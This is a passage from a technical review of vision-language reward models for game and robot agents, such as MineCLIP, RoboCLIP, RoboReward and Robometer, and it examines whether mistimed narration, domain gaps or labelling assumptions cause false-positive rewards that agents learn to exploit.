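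Detecting a 15-point difference in success at hunting chickens would take about 31 runs per version, assuming an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level. This estimate is based on the cleaned-data reward, for which success varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Success at shearing halfway through training varied less, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the random sample, so about a dozen runs per version might be enough.

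Besides whether the agent succeeds, the researchers should record the reward model's raw score around each logged event and where the agent spends its time. If an agent trained on late speech lingers beside sheep it has already shorn, and one trained on early speech circles unshorn sheep, that would be strong evidence that the timing of the speech caused the behavior.

No one seems to have run this experiment, though recent studies contain parts of it. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026) describes training on video and sound after shuffling the audio of 15 percent of the pairs. The amount of added misalignment is therefore known, but the tests concern retrieval and involve no agents. It is also much lower than in the how-to videos that Han and colleagues annotated, where 85 percent of sentences were not well aligned.

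*AVTime* (2026) shifted events in timed video captions by up to 8 percent of a video's length. The average reward fell by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while light rewording changed it by only 0.001, which shows that a reward can respond specifically to timing. But the paper made these shifts when scoring finished captions, so we can't infer from the result what a reward model learns from mistimed training data.

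*SWAM* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It compares descriptions used to train a robot's model of the world and its actions, and finds that detailed, accurately matched language improves control in new situations. However, the robot does not learn from a reward, and the experiments vary the richness of the descriptions rather than the timing of the words.

Much of the material for the Minecraft version is already public. Ding and colleagues have released training code that also covers the plain MineCLIP architecture. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with four graphics processors, and their data release lists each text with the start and end times of its clip. Anyone who can still download the videos could make the shifted versions by adding a few seconds to those times.

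## Robots rewarded by a model trained on how-to videos

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewarded simulated robot arms with a model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of how-to videos in which the speech often doesn't match the picture. MineCLIP learned from footage of the same game its agents played, but HowTo100M contains no footage of robots handling objects. When a reward like RoboCLIP's fails, the difference between the training videos and the robot's task is therefore at least as plausible a cause as the narration.

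### How RoboCLIP scores an episode

1. The robot acts for an episode of 128 steps while the system records it on video.
2. The system cuts the recording down to 32 frames and crops them to the size the model expects.
3. The video encoder of S3D, a video-language model, turns the 32 frames into a list of numbers, $z^v$.
4. S3D also turns a description of the task into a list, $z^d$. The description can be a phrase, such as "robot closing green drawer", or a video of the task.
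5. The robot receives the dot product of the two lists at the last step $T$, and nothing before then:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z^d \cdot z^v & t = T \end{cases}$$

MineCLIP's similarity score depends only on the angle between two vectors, but RoboCLIP's reward is a dot product, which also grows with their lengths. Suppose the task vector $z^d$ has length 1. An episode whose vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with $z^d$ earns 1.8, while one with length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 earns 3.0. RoboCLIP also doesn't compare the task description with competing phrases, so an episode that scores high for every phrase still earns a high reward.

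Sontakke and colleagues do not name the loss used to train their S3D weights, but it was almost certainly MIL-NCE, which lets a clip match any of several neighbouring sentences. Miech and colleagues used MIL-NCE to train an S3D model on HowTo100M and released the weights. Their clips lasted 3.2 seconds at ten frames per second, or 32 frames, and RoboCLIP also uses 32. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says that RoboCLIP shares the InfoNCE loss with CLIP, which is consistent with MIL-NCE, a variant of InfoNCE. If the loss was MIL-NCE, the model already had some tolerance for offsets of several seconds before anyone used it as a reward.

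### Why one score per episode is less sensitive to timing

If narrators tend to name an action early or late, a reward at every step can keep the agent in the wrong phase of the task. This offset matters less when the agent gets a single score at the end, because a finished episode contains the approach, the action and the aftermath. The agent also can't collect that score repeatedly by waiting.

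How much this helps depends on how the model combines the frames. In the earlier shearing example, the learned values were 1.5 for approaching, 0.6 for shearing and 0.9 for walking away. The table compares an agent that only approaches with one that splits its time equally among the three phases.

| How the model scores the whole episode | Approach only | All three phases |
|---|---|---|
| It averages the parts | 1.5 | 1.0 |
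| It uses the best-matching part | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| It recognizes the complete sequence | Lower | Higher |

If the model averages over time, the single score has the same flaw as a reward given at every step. S3D combines neighbouring frames in its lower layers, so it can respond to movement, but it averages over time at the end. It probably falls between the first and last rows.

Giving each episode a single score doesn't solve the problem of performative narration, which can still raise the score of a failed episode. How-to videos also rarely show failure, so the model has few examples for learning to distinguish a closed drawer from one that is nearly closed.

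The single score doesn't identify which of the robot's 128 actions helped. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward is worth about 28 percent of its full value when measured from the first step. The score is still more informative than a reward for success alone, because two failed episodes can earn different amounts.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tested RoboReward, a newer model that rates a whole episode from 1 to 5, on opening a microwave in simulation. Training with RoboReward led to more success than training with a reward for success alone, but less than training with any of the methods that gave a reward at each step. The timing of the reward may not explain the whole gap, because those methods also differed from RoboReward in other ways.

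Scoring every step risks rewarding a robot before it finishes the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model to check after each step whether a robot had placed a nut on a peg. The model often gave a positive result too early, and the robot learned to collect these false rewards without ever completing the task.

### What the robots learned

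Sontakke and colleagues first checked whether S3D's scores tracked the true reward in Metaworld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They collected ten videos per task with varying true rewards and scored them against the descriptions of all the tasks. For each task, the true reward correlated most strongly with the score for the correct description.

This is encouraging, but the strongest of several correlations may still be weak. The figure's caption also describes a simpler comparison, between the videos and the descriptions, which a model could pass by recognizing a drawer or a button. Sontakke and colleagues remark that the model identified all the objects correctly.

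They then trained robots on three Metaworld tasks with the phrases "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" (for a door) and "robot pushing red button". The robots completed the tasks before any training on the true reward, and earned more than twice as much true reward as robots trained with two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. These methods train a second network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from a demonstrator's, and reward the robot when the network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

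The main claim, a two- to threefold gain, comes from comparisons like this. GAIL and AIRL had the advantage of receiving the exact positions of objects, while RoboCLIP's reward used only the picture. But GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations and received only one, so beating them is a modest test of the reward.

Sontakke and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the policy with the highest true reward. This would hide the problem if the learned reward began to mislead the robot late in training. They list the practice among their limitations because the true reward would not be available for selecting a policy on a real robot.

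In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, they replaced the phrase with a video of a robot doing the task once. The robot learned to move a kettle, slide open one cabinet and swing open another, while the imitation baselines mostly failed to touch the objects. It also copied the demonstrator's style. It twirled its wrist on the way to the hinged cabinet's handle, as the demonstrator had, but missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

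Videos from outside the simulator also worked. Videos of an animated hand pushing a button, an animated hand opening a drawer and a person opening a fridge each served as the description of a similar Metaworld task. The robot again earned two to three times as much reward as the baselines.

On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug or opening a tap, robots rewarded through phrases or videos from outside the simulator sometimes approached the object but didn't finish the task. Training on one full demonstration, including the actions, let the robots finish. Sontakke and colleagues also report that later training on the true reward could be unstable, possibly because RoboCLIP's rewards are much smaller.

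### Weaker results in later comparisons

Other teams have since used RoboCLIP as a baseline for their own methods. Most got poor results with it, though they had little reason to tune it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, tested the phrase version of RoboCLIP on opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole, and it performed poorly on all three. They got the code from RoboCLIP's developers, and two of the team had worked on RoboCLIP, so a faulty copy is unlikely. But RoboCLIP was originally tested on a different set of three tasks and with a different learning algorithm.

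In a trial in *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot trained with RoboCLIP approached a window but did not close it. Sontakke and colleagues saw the same partial success on their harder tasks.

Alakuijala and colleagues fine-tuned RoboCLIP on about 1,600 successful and 1,300 failed robot videos from 40 Metaworld tasks, and added a reward for true success. On six other tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for robots trained with the success reward alone and 72 percent for those trained with the team's own model. The nine-point gain over the success reward alone is smaller than the 12-point uncertainty in RoboCLIP's 50 percent figure.

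They also gave each model one correct attempt and five incorrect ones and checked which it scored highest. RoboCLIP picked the correct attempt 46 percent of the time, well above the 17 percent expected from guessing, but its accuracy on individual tests ranged from 88 percent down to 4 percent. At 4 percent, well below chance, the model consistently scores a wrong attempt highest, and a robot can learn to exploit that kind of error.

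*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that RoboCLIP scored 45 on a Metaworld reaching task, compared with 25 for the environment's own reward. RoboCLIP scored slightly higher on two other tasks and lower on making a one-legged robot stand, but these three differences are within the reported uncertainty.

Gumbsch and colleagues used the video version and specified tasks with robot demonstrations. In preliminary tests, the raw rewards for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by a factor of up to a thousand.

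The variation may arise partly because a dot product depends on how large the numbers in each list are. Contrastive training also compares clips only with sentences, so it never directly controls the dot product of two videos. Whatever the cause, a reward that varies this much among successes gives the robot a strong incentive to imitate details that are irrelevant to success.

The team rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 before training robots on four Metaworld tasks. Robots trained with RoboCLIP's rewards still never succeeded, although those trained with the true reward succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. The rescaling set all scores outside a chosen range to 0 or 1, so it may have erased some useful differences between them.

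### Narration or unfamiliar pictures?

The domain gap alone could explain any of these failures. S3D learned what closing a drawer looks like from videos of human hands in real rooms, and a simulated metal arm looks quite different. Narration could also have contributed, since HowTo100M contains more evidence about which objects are in view than about which actions are taking place. A model that recognizes objects better than actions would reward a robot for approaching a window. But approaching is also the easier part of the task, and a robot that receives one reward per episode may never discover the rest.

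RoboCLIP's different ways of describing a task offer a partial test, because they make different demands on the model.

| Task description | Depends on matching words to video | Depends on matching humans to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Yes | Yes |
| Video of a person | No | Yes |
| Video of a robot | No | No |

If a video of a person worked on a task where the phrase failed, the likely cause of the failure would be the link between words and video. If only the robot's video worked, the likely cause would be the domain gap. This comparison requires testing all three on the same task, which the published experiments mostly don't do. Sontakke and colleagues, for example, tested phrases in Metaworld and plain robot videos in Franka Kitchen.

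Pushing a button is the only task described with both a phrase and a video of a hand, though the video is animated. Both descriptions led to results at least twice as good as the imitation baselines, so there is no sign that the phrase was the weak point.

They came closest to comparing a phrase with a robot video on closing a drawer. They had a video of a robot pushing a button, and changed its list of numbers by arithmetic:

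$$z^{\text{edited}} = z^{\text{video}}(\text{push button}) - z^{\text{text}}(\text{button}) + z^{\text{text}}(\text{drawer})$$

Before any training on the true reward, robots did better with this edited list than with a phrase alone. The words "button" and "drawer" evidently carried usable information about objects, even though the model learned them from loosely synchronized narration. The video added information about how a robot arm looks and moves, which a phrase cannot supply. That favours the domain gap as an explanation, though a phrase could also fall short because the model learned too little about pushing from narration.

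Even if robot videos clearly worked better than phrases as task descriptions, narration could still be one cause of the bad rewards. Using a video avoids language only while the robot is learning. S3D's video encoder was itself trained with speech, and contrastive training moves clips closer together when similar words accompany them. If cooks say "close the oven" both while reaching for the door and while shutting it, the encoder may place the two moments close together, which would make them hard to distinguish by comparing videos. The results of Gumbsch and colleagues show that removing the phrase is not enough to make the reward work, but they cannot show whether the encoder's problem comes from its training with speech or from being applied to videos of robots.

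Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *ReWiND*, testing reward models on 17 Metaworld tasks. One of the models, LIV, had learned from the purpose-made narration of EPIC-KITCHENS. The table shows how well each model's score tracked progress through successful demonstrations, and how well it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. In both columns, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

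| Model | Progress | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LIV | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on 100 robot demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReWiND, trained on the same demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.76 |

RoboCLIP was designed to score only complete episodes, so the progress test puts it at a disadvantage. It also failed at ranking attempts, which is closer to its purpose. LIV, which was trained on cleaner narration, did no better, but it improved greatly after training on a small number of robot videos. These results are the best evidence here that the domain gap is enough to ruin such a reward. They do not rule out a further effect of narration, because bad narration cannot noticeably lower the accuracy of a model that already fails completely on robots. LIV also scores single images, so training narration is not the only difference between the two models.

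Newer methods differ from RoboCLIP in too many ways to isolate the effect of narration. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method consistently outperformed RoboCLIP on simulated tasks for humanoid robots and robot arms. The method scores the robot with a different video-language model, ViCLIP, but it also films the robot from several sides and adds the task's normal reward. Replacing only S3D with ViCLIP in RoboCLIP would show how much the results depend on S3D, but not whether S3D's training speech, training videos or design caused any difference.

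The model's design is another possible cause. Like MineCLIP, S3D encodes video and text separately. Alakuijala and colleagues compared reward models that encode the two separately with ones that encode them jointly. With the same training data and settings, the separate design picked the correct robot attempt 60 percent of the time and the joint design 80 percent. The gap was smaller under some other settings, but the joint design was never worse. Separate encoding may therefore lose details of task completion even when every caption is accurate.

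Testing S3D on videos of people would remove the domain gap. Researchers could film a person closing a drawer, then film them stopping just short of closing it, and then reaching towards it without touching it. They could then check whether the phrase "closing a drawer" scores highest for the first video. If it did, the robots' failures would mostly reflect unfamiliar images. If it did not, training the same network on the same how-to videos with re-timed or rewritten speech would show how much of the error came from the narration.

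Current reward models for robots, such as RoboReward and *Robometer* (2026), learn from recorded robot episodes with task labels. Using this data removes both the narration and much of the domain gap, so the models' success cannot show which of the two limited RoboCLIP.

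## Reward errors that appear without any narration

If reward models trained without loosely timed narration make the same mistakes, such narration cannot be the only cause. Two groups of models allow this comparison: those trained on accurately labelled play to reward game agents, and those trained on recorded robot episodes to reward robots.

### Accurate labels, wrong rewards

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents to follow written walkthroughs in three games:

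- **Crafter** is a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The walkthrough leads to mining a diamond.
- **Montezuma's Revenge** is an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The walkthrough has 97 instructions, such as "jump over the skull".
- **Minigrid** shows rooms and objects as simple shapes. The agent has to touch at least three objects in the right order.

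The reward was a similarity score between the agent's play and the current instruction. The team computed it with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, after fine-tuning the model on footage of each game. For Crafter and Minigrid, the team recorded programs that already played well and labelled the footage using the game's internal records or the assigned task, which gave 80,000 pairs of clips and descriptions. For Montezuma's Revenge, the team wrote about 300 descriptions by hand. None of this text was speech, and the team took care that each description matched its clip.

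They tested two versions of the reward. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores a stretch of recent play. To check what the scores depended on, the team damaged matching pairs in four ways:

1. They played the frames backwards.
2. They negated the instruction, as in "do not climb the ladder".
3. They joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the clips or the instructions.
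4. They joined two pairs in the same way, then left out one clip or one instruction.

All four changes should lower the score sharply. The damaged pairs kept high scores in all three games, even though fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples.

A model that mostly recognizes objects will score a clip of someone climbing a ladder about the same when it is played backwards, because both versions show the same person and ladder. This could explain why MineCLIP tends to give similar rewards whenever the target is in view, even without mistimed narration.

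The team then trained agents and compared the instruction rewards with DEIR, a language-free reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The scores below combine success rates across many subtasks, and their scale differs between games.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
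| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The result is clearest in Minigrid, where agents with the novelty reward scored 55.5 and adding Pixl2R lowered their score to 17.3. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge are small. In Crafter, the walkthrough itself was part of the problem, because a fixed list of steps does not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Even a perfect reward for following that list might have hurt performance.

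Huang and colleagues also found that agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. In the other games, many rewards came before the agent reached its goal. In Minigrid, many also came too late, which the team attributes to images unlike any in CLIP's original training data. A timing offset in narration would also produce early and late rewards, but the training text here had no such offset.

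A good result on recorded play did not prevent these errors. On held-out Crafter clips, ELLM- had a precision of 0.98, so only 2 percent of its rewards were false positives. The F1 score in the same table implies a figure closer to 24 percent, unless the paper calculated the two differently. The team attributes the errors to agents wandering into situations that the expert footage never showed.

### Why a false positive may cost more than a missed reward

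Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The argument goes as follows:

1. The game gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. From a state $s$ that is $T$ steps from the goal, the best possible discounted return is $V^*(s) = \gamma^T$.
2. A reward for following instructions works like an estimate $h(s)$ of that value, because an agent that has completed more of the walkthrough is probably closer to the goal.
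3. A false negative makes $h$ too low. A false positive makes it too high, because the agent still has to go back and do what the model has already credited.
4. A theorem from earlier work on such estimates limits how much they can worsen the final policy.

For step 3, suppose the goal is 100 steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The true value is $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. If the model wrongly credits an instruction that takes 50 of those steps, the estimate becomes $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61.

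The theorem in step 4 gives this bound on the loss caused by $h$:

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best value under the combined reward. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is larger when training relies less on $h$. The first sum runs over states on the best path and grows when $h$ is too low. The second runs over the states the agent visits. If $h$ is suitably conservative everywhere, the second sum is never positive and drops out of the bound. If $h$ is too high somewhere, the second sum can be positive, and it can grow further because the agent is drawn to the overrated states and spends more time there.

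The argument assumes that definite game states show whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction, and that following the walkthrough leads towards the goal. It also compares upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit does not prove that learning will be slower. The formal version has a gap too, because the appendix defines $h$ as the true value multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which could never be too high. The case against false positives therefore depends on the looser definition in the main text.

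Another part of the paper helps to estimate how much a missed reward slows learning. Without any signal, learning resembles a random walk, whose duration grows with the square of the distance. Ten equal stages of length 1 with a reward after each take about 10 units of time, while one stage of length 10 takes 100. If the model misses one intermediate reward, two stages merge into one of length 2, which takes 4 units, and the total rises from 10 to 12. By this reasoning, an occasional false negative slows learning only a little, but missing every intermediate reward makes it take about ten times as long.

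The most informative experiment used no learned model. In the opening rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, the team read the agent's position from the game and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect reward. They combined most versions of this reward with RND, another novelty reward. Higher values in the last column mean that the agent learned faster, learned more, or both.

| Reward | Reached the exit | Learning |
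|---|---|---|
| Game's own only | 0% | None |
| Novelty only | 100% | 0.55 |
| Perfect instruction reward only | 100% | 0.29 |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.61 |
| Novelty and small rewards near each target | 73% | 0.18 |
| Novelty and rewards for instructions in any order | 17% | 0.05 |

Removing the instruction reward entirely, which is equivalent to missing every success, lowered learning only from 0.61 to 0.55, while adding small rewards near each target lowered it to 0.18. Those small rewards closely resemble what mistimed narration might teach a model to give, since the agent collects them for being near a target without completing the instruction. When the order of the instructions did not matter, the agent kept following the last one and heading for the door without the key that opens it.

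But whether missed rewards are harmless depends on the novelty reward. Agents with neither novelty nor instruction rewards never reached the exit. MineCLIP's agents had no novelty reward, so missed rewards could have hurt them more than this experiment suggests.

In another test, the team either removed a given percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the two amounts are hard to compare because a tenth of the map contains far more places than a tenth of the few rewarded targets.

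### Rewarding an instruction once

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose BiMI, short for binary mutual information. For each instruction, the agent receives

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p,\ 0\right)$$

and receives it only once. They set the threshold $\hat q$ so that about 90 percent of correct examples pass it. The number $p$ is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the score passed the threshold. If the score for "climb the ladder" passes at 40 percent of steps, the reward for that instruction falls to 0.6. An instruction that seems to succeed all the time therefore earns almost nothing.

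| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BiMI raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Most of that gain came from the one-time binary reward, which reached 31.2 without subtracting $p$. In Crafter, subtracting $p$ hurt performance because an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction penalizes frequent success.

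Combining BiMI with novelty clearly improved on novelty alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, the gain of one or two points was within the reported variation, and in Crafter, the agents still did much worse than with no instruction reward.

### What this implies for narration

Nobody has tried BiMI on a reward learned from narrated footage, but its formula suggests which flaws it could handle.

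Off-topic speech narrows the reward gap between right and wrong behaviour, but right behaviour still scores higher. A threshold can still separate the two, so BiMI should work fairly well here.

A timing offset causes both kinds of error, a false positive for approaching the sheep and a false negative for shearing it. Giving the reward only once would stop the agent from collecting more by circling the sheep, but in Huang and colleagues' system, the reward also moves the agent on to the next instruction. If the score passes the threshold during the approach, the system counts the sheep as shorn and the agent has no reason to use the shears.

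Performative narration is the worst match. If failure scores higher than success, no threshold can accept success and reject failure. The subtraction worsens this because it mainly reduces rewards for common events. A sheep that walks into lava at one step in a thousand would still earn a reward of 0.999.

### What current robot reward models learn from

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour and sorts them by what they estimate. Twelve estimate whether the task is done, 29 how far along it is, 23 which of two attempts or states is better, and 26 how much time or reward remains, while the other 24 combine several of these. The survey includes RoboCLIP, whose encoder was trained on narrated how-to videos, but recent models mostly learn from robot recordings paired with written instructions.

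RoboReward, which grades a complete episode from 1 to 5, is a typical example. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) drew on a collection of about a million robot demonstrations to train it. Nearly all of these show success, so a model trained on them alone could do well by always answering 5. The team therefore created failures from the successes, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short. For example, when they changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove", a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot received a low grade. They also added real robot attempts, including failures, graded by people.

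Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. Each labeling method depends on its own assumption.

| Training material | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frame order or elapsed time in demonstrations | Later means better | Waiting or useless motion counts as progress |
| Demonstrations played backwards | Setbacks look like progress in reverse | The model misses real setbacks, such as a dropped cup |
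| Demonstrations cut short | A shorter video shows an unfinished task | A task finished before the cut gets too low a grade |
| Changed instructions | A language model can judge how well the old video fits the new words | The reward model copies its mistakes |
| Simulated failures | Real failures look like the simulator's | Unfamiliar failures get high scores |
| Comparisons by a vision-language model | Its preferences are right | The reward model inherits its preferences |

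The most important assumption is that later means better, because time labels need no annotation and many models use them. Suppose a ten-second demonstration of shearing has eight seconds of approach, one of shearing and one of walking away. A label equal to the fraction of the video elapsed reaches 0.8 before the shears touch the sheep and keeps rising after the wool is off. A model trained on such labels would give an agent a high reward for standing next to a sheep, and its score would peak too late, errors that resemble the effects of mistimed narration.

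The assumption that a robot gets closer to finishing as time passes holds far more often than the assumption that narration describes what is visible. The first is usually true in successful demonstrations, whereas most sentences in the annotated cooking videos described nothing visible. But it fails when a robot gets stuck, drops something or undoes its own work, which an agent in training does constantly.

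These models are an imperfect comparison group because RoboReward and many others start from general vision-language models, which may have learned partly from web videos with transcripts. Their later training contains no loosely synchronized narration, but effects of the earlier training could remain. CLIP was originally trained on captioned pictures, so Huang and colleagues' experiments are cleaner on this point.

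### Progress scores and what the robot achieved

Liang and colleagues tested whether current models reward progress on the task or merely signs that usually accompany it. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost. All the robots were running learned policies, so their failures were natural ones. Four sets of videos separate success from something that looks like it:

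- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right motion without the result, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot handles the wrong object, puts it in the wrong place, or does things in the wrong order.
- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves something and then loses it, as when it shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf.
- **Visibility:** the camera does not show whether the robot succeeded.

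The team tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were built to judge robots, seven were general vision-language models, and one chooses between fixed answers.

Many evaluators were good at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85 percent of tasks, against 44 percent for a random choice. The evaluators differed widely in how they scored failed attempts. In the first two sets, Flora-Rewarder gave 3 percent of failures a score typical of success, compared with 9 percent for Robometer and 72 percent for VLAC-8B.

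Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The team compared frames one second apart whenever the true state of the task had changed. The state had improved in 90 percent of these pairs and worsened in 10 percent. With a single camera, no evaluator had an F1 above 0.37 (out of 1) for detecting setbacks. An evaluator that always answered "better" would have a higher average across improvements and setbacks than half of the specialized models.

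General models noticed drops much more often than they would by chance, but they were barely better than chance at noticing when a robot put something in the wrong place. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raises its score to full completion. Unlike a drop, a misplaced object looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction.

Liang and colleagues compared evaluators' scores with elapsed time and with the true state of the task in 131 episodes where the robot had a setback or never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task's state in most of these episodes. The median difference between the two correlations was small, never exceeding 0.05. This supports the worry that these models have learned to treat later as better, but it doesn't mean that they ignore the task.

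A popular test would miss this problem because it measures how well a model's scores rise with time in successful videos, and a score based only on elapsed time would pass perfectly. RoboReward did well on this test, with a correlation of 0.81, but had the lowest setback score of all the specialized models, 0.07. It left its grade unchanged in 73 percent of the cases where the state of the task had changed. It registered only 26 percent of real improvements, so it would produce many false negatives as a step-by-step reward. It is designed to grade complete episodes, for which such coarse grades matter less.

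General models made an error on the Visibility set that resembles rewarding unrelated scenery. In 22 videos, the camera shows nothing of the task. When the team showed the models two frames at a time and asked whether things had got better or worse, six of the seven answered "better" in 55 to 99 percent of cases. The question did not allow "I can't tell", so part of this error comes from the test. When the models saw whole videos and could repeat a score, they mostly did.

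### Training a robot against a fixed reward

RoboReward was useful despite its errors. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each result 20 times. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 percent with RoboReward's grades, and to 75 percent when a person supplied the reward. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 percent with RoboReward and to 90 percent with a person.

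However, a rising success rate can hide a growing error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and kept the reward model fixed while the robot learned. At the start, the robot opened the middle drawer 17.2 percent of the time and opened the upper one instead 14.1 percent of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

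| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True success, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with either learned reward made the robot better at the task but more likely to choose the wrong drawer. The true reward did not have this effect. The same problem appeared on a real robot arm, where the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent before training and 10.0 percent with the true reward.

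Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is how often the original policy produces an episode $\tau$, the best new policy produces it in proportion to

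$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in Huang and colleagues' bound) lets the policy move further. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for the episodes it can replace. It does not have to beat success.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer episodes and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every episode received the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5, the success rate would rise from 17 to 30 percent and the wrong-drawer rate from 14 to 23 percent. The measured rates were 27 percent for success and 25 percent for the wrong drawer.

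RoboReward's scores were generally too high. Successes and attempts on the wrong drawer both averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall average was 0.79, so even the other failures must have averaged about 0.72. Robometer had already found that RoboReward gives high scores to attempts with the wrong object, and that these false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour.

A second task shows that a reward model can rank failure above success even when it hasn't learned from entertainers. The robot had to stack a bright red cube and leave a similar one alone. In one arrangement, Robometer gave stacks of the wrong cube an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, apparently because it gave higher scores to cubes from the wrong cube's position. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often in this arrangement but not in two others.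 Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in this arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in each of the other two.

Their test needs only a few hundred episodes from the untrained policy. Someone labels the failures of interest, and the reward is suspect if it scores these failures above the episodes they compete with. The test's predictions were right in all nine cases they tried, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Researchers could apply the same test to MineCLIP by recording an untrained agent, picking out the episodes in which it circles a sheep without shearing it, and checking whether these score above average.

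Luo and colleagues also found a fix that works in simulators. After each episode, they return every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position, re-render the frames, and score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earns no extra reward. With this reward, correct drawer openings rose by 14.1 points and wrong ones by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. The fix would help with an agent that hunts a cow instead of a sheep. It would not help with an agent that circles the sheep, because the instruction mentions the sheep.

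### Symptoms with and without narration

The table lists four symptoms of rewards learned from narrated footage and shows whether each also appears in models trained without narration. A "yes" means that narration is not necessary for the symptom, though it may still have contributed in the original case.

| Symptom | Example after training on narration | Without narration? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
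| Reward for approaching | RoboCLIP's robot approached a window but did not close it | Yes | Huang and colleagues' agents often received rewards before reaching the goal, and time labels credit the approach by design |
| Reward for the object alone | MineCLIP gave similar rewards whenever the target was in view | Probably | Reversed clips and negated instructions kept high scores, but nobody scored the object by itself |
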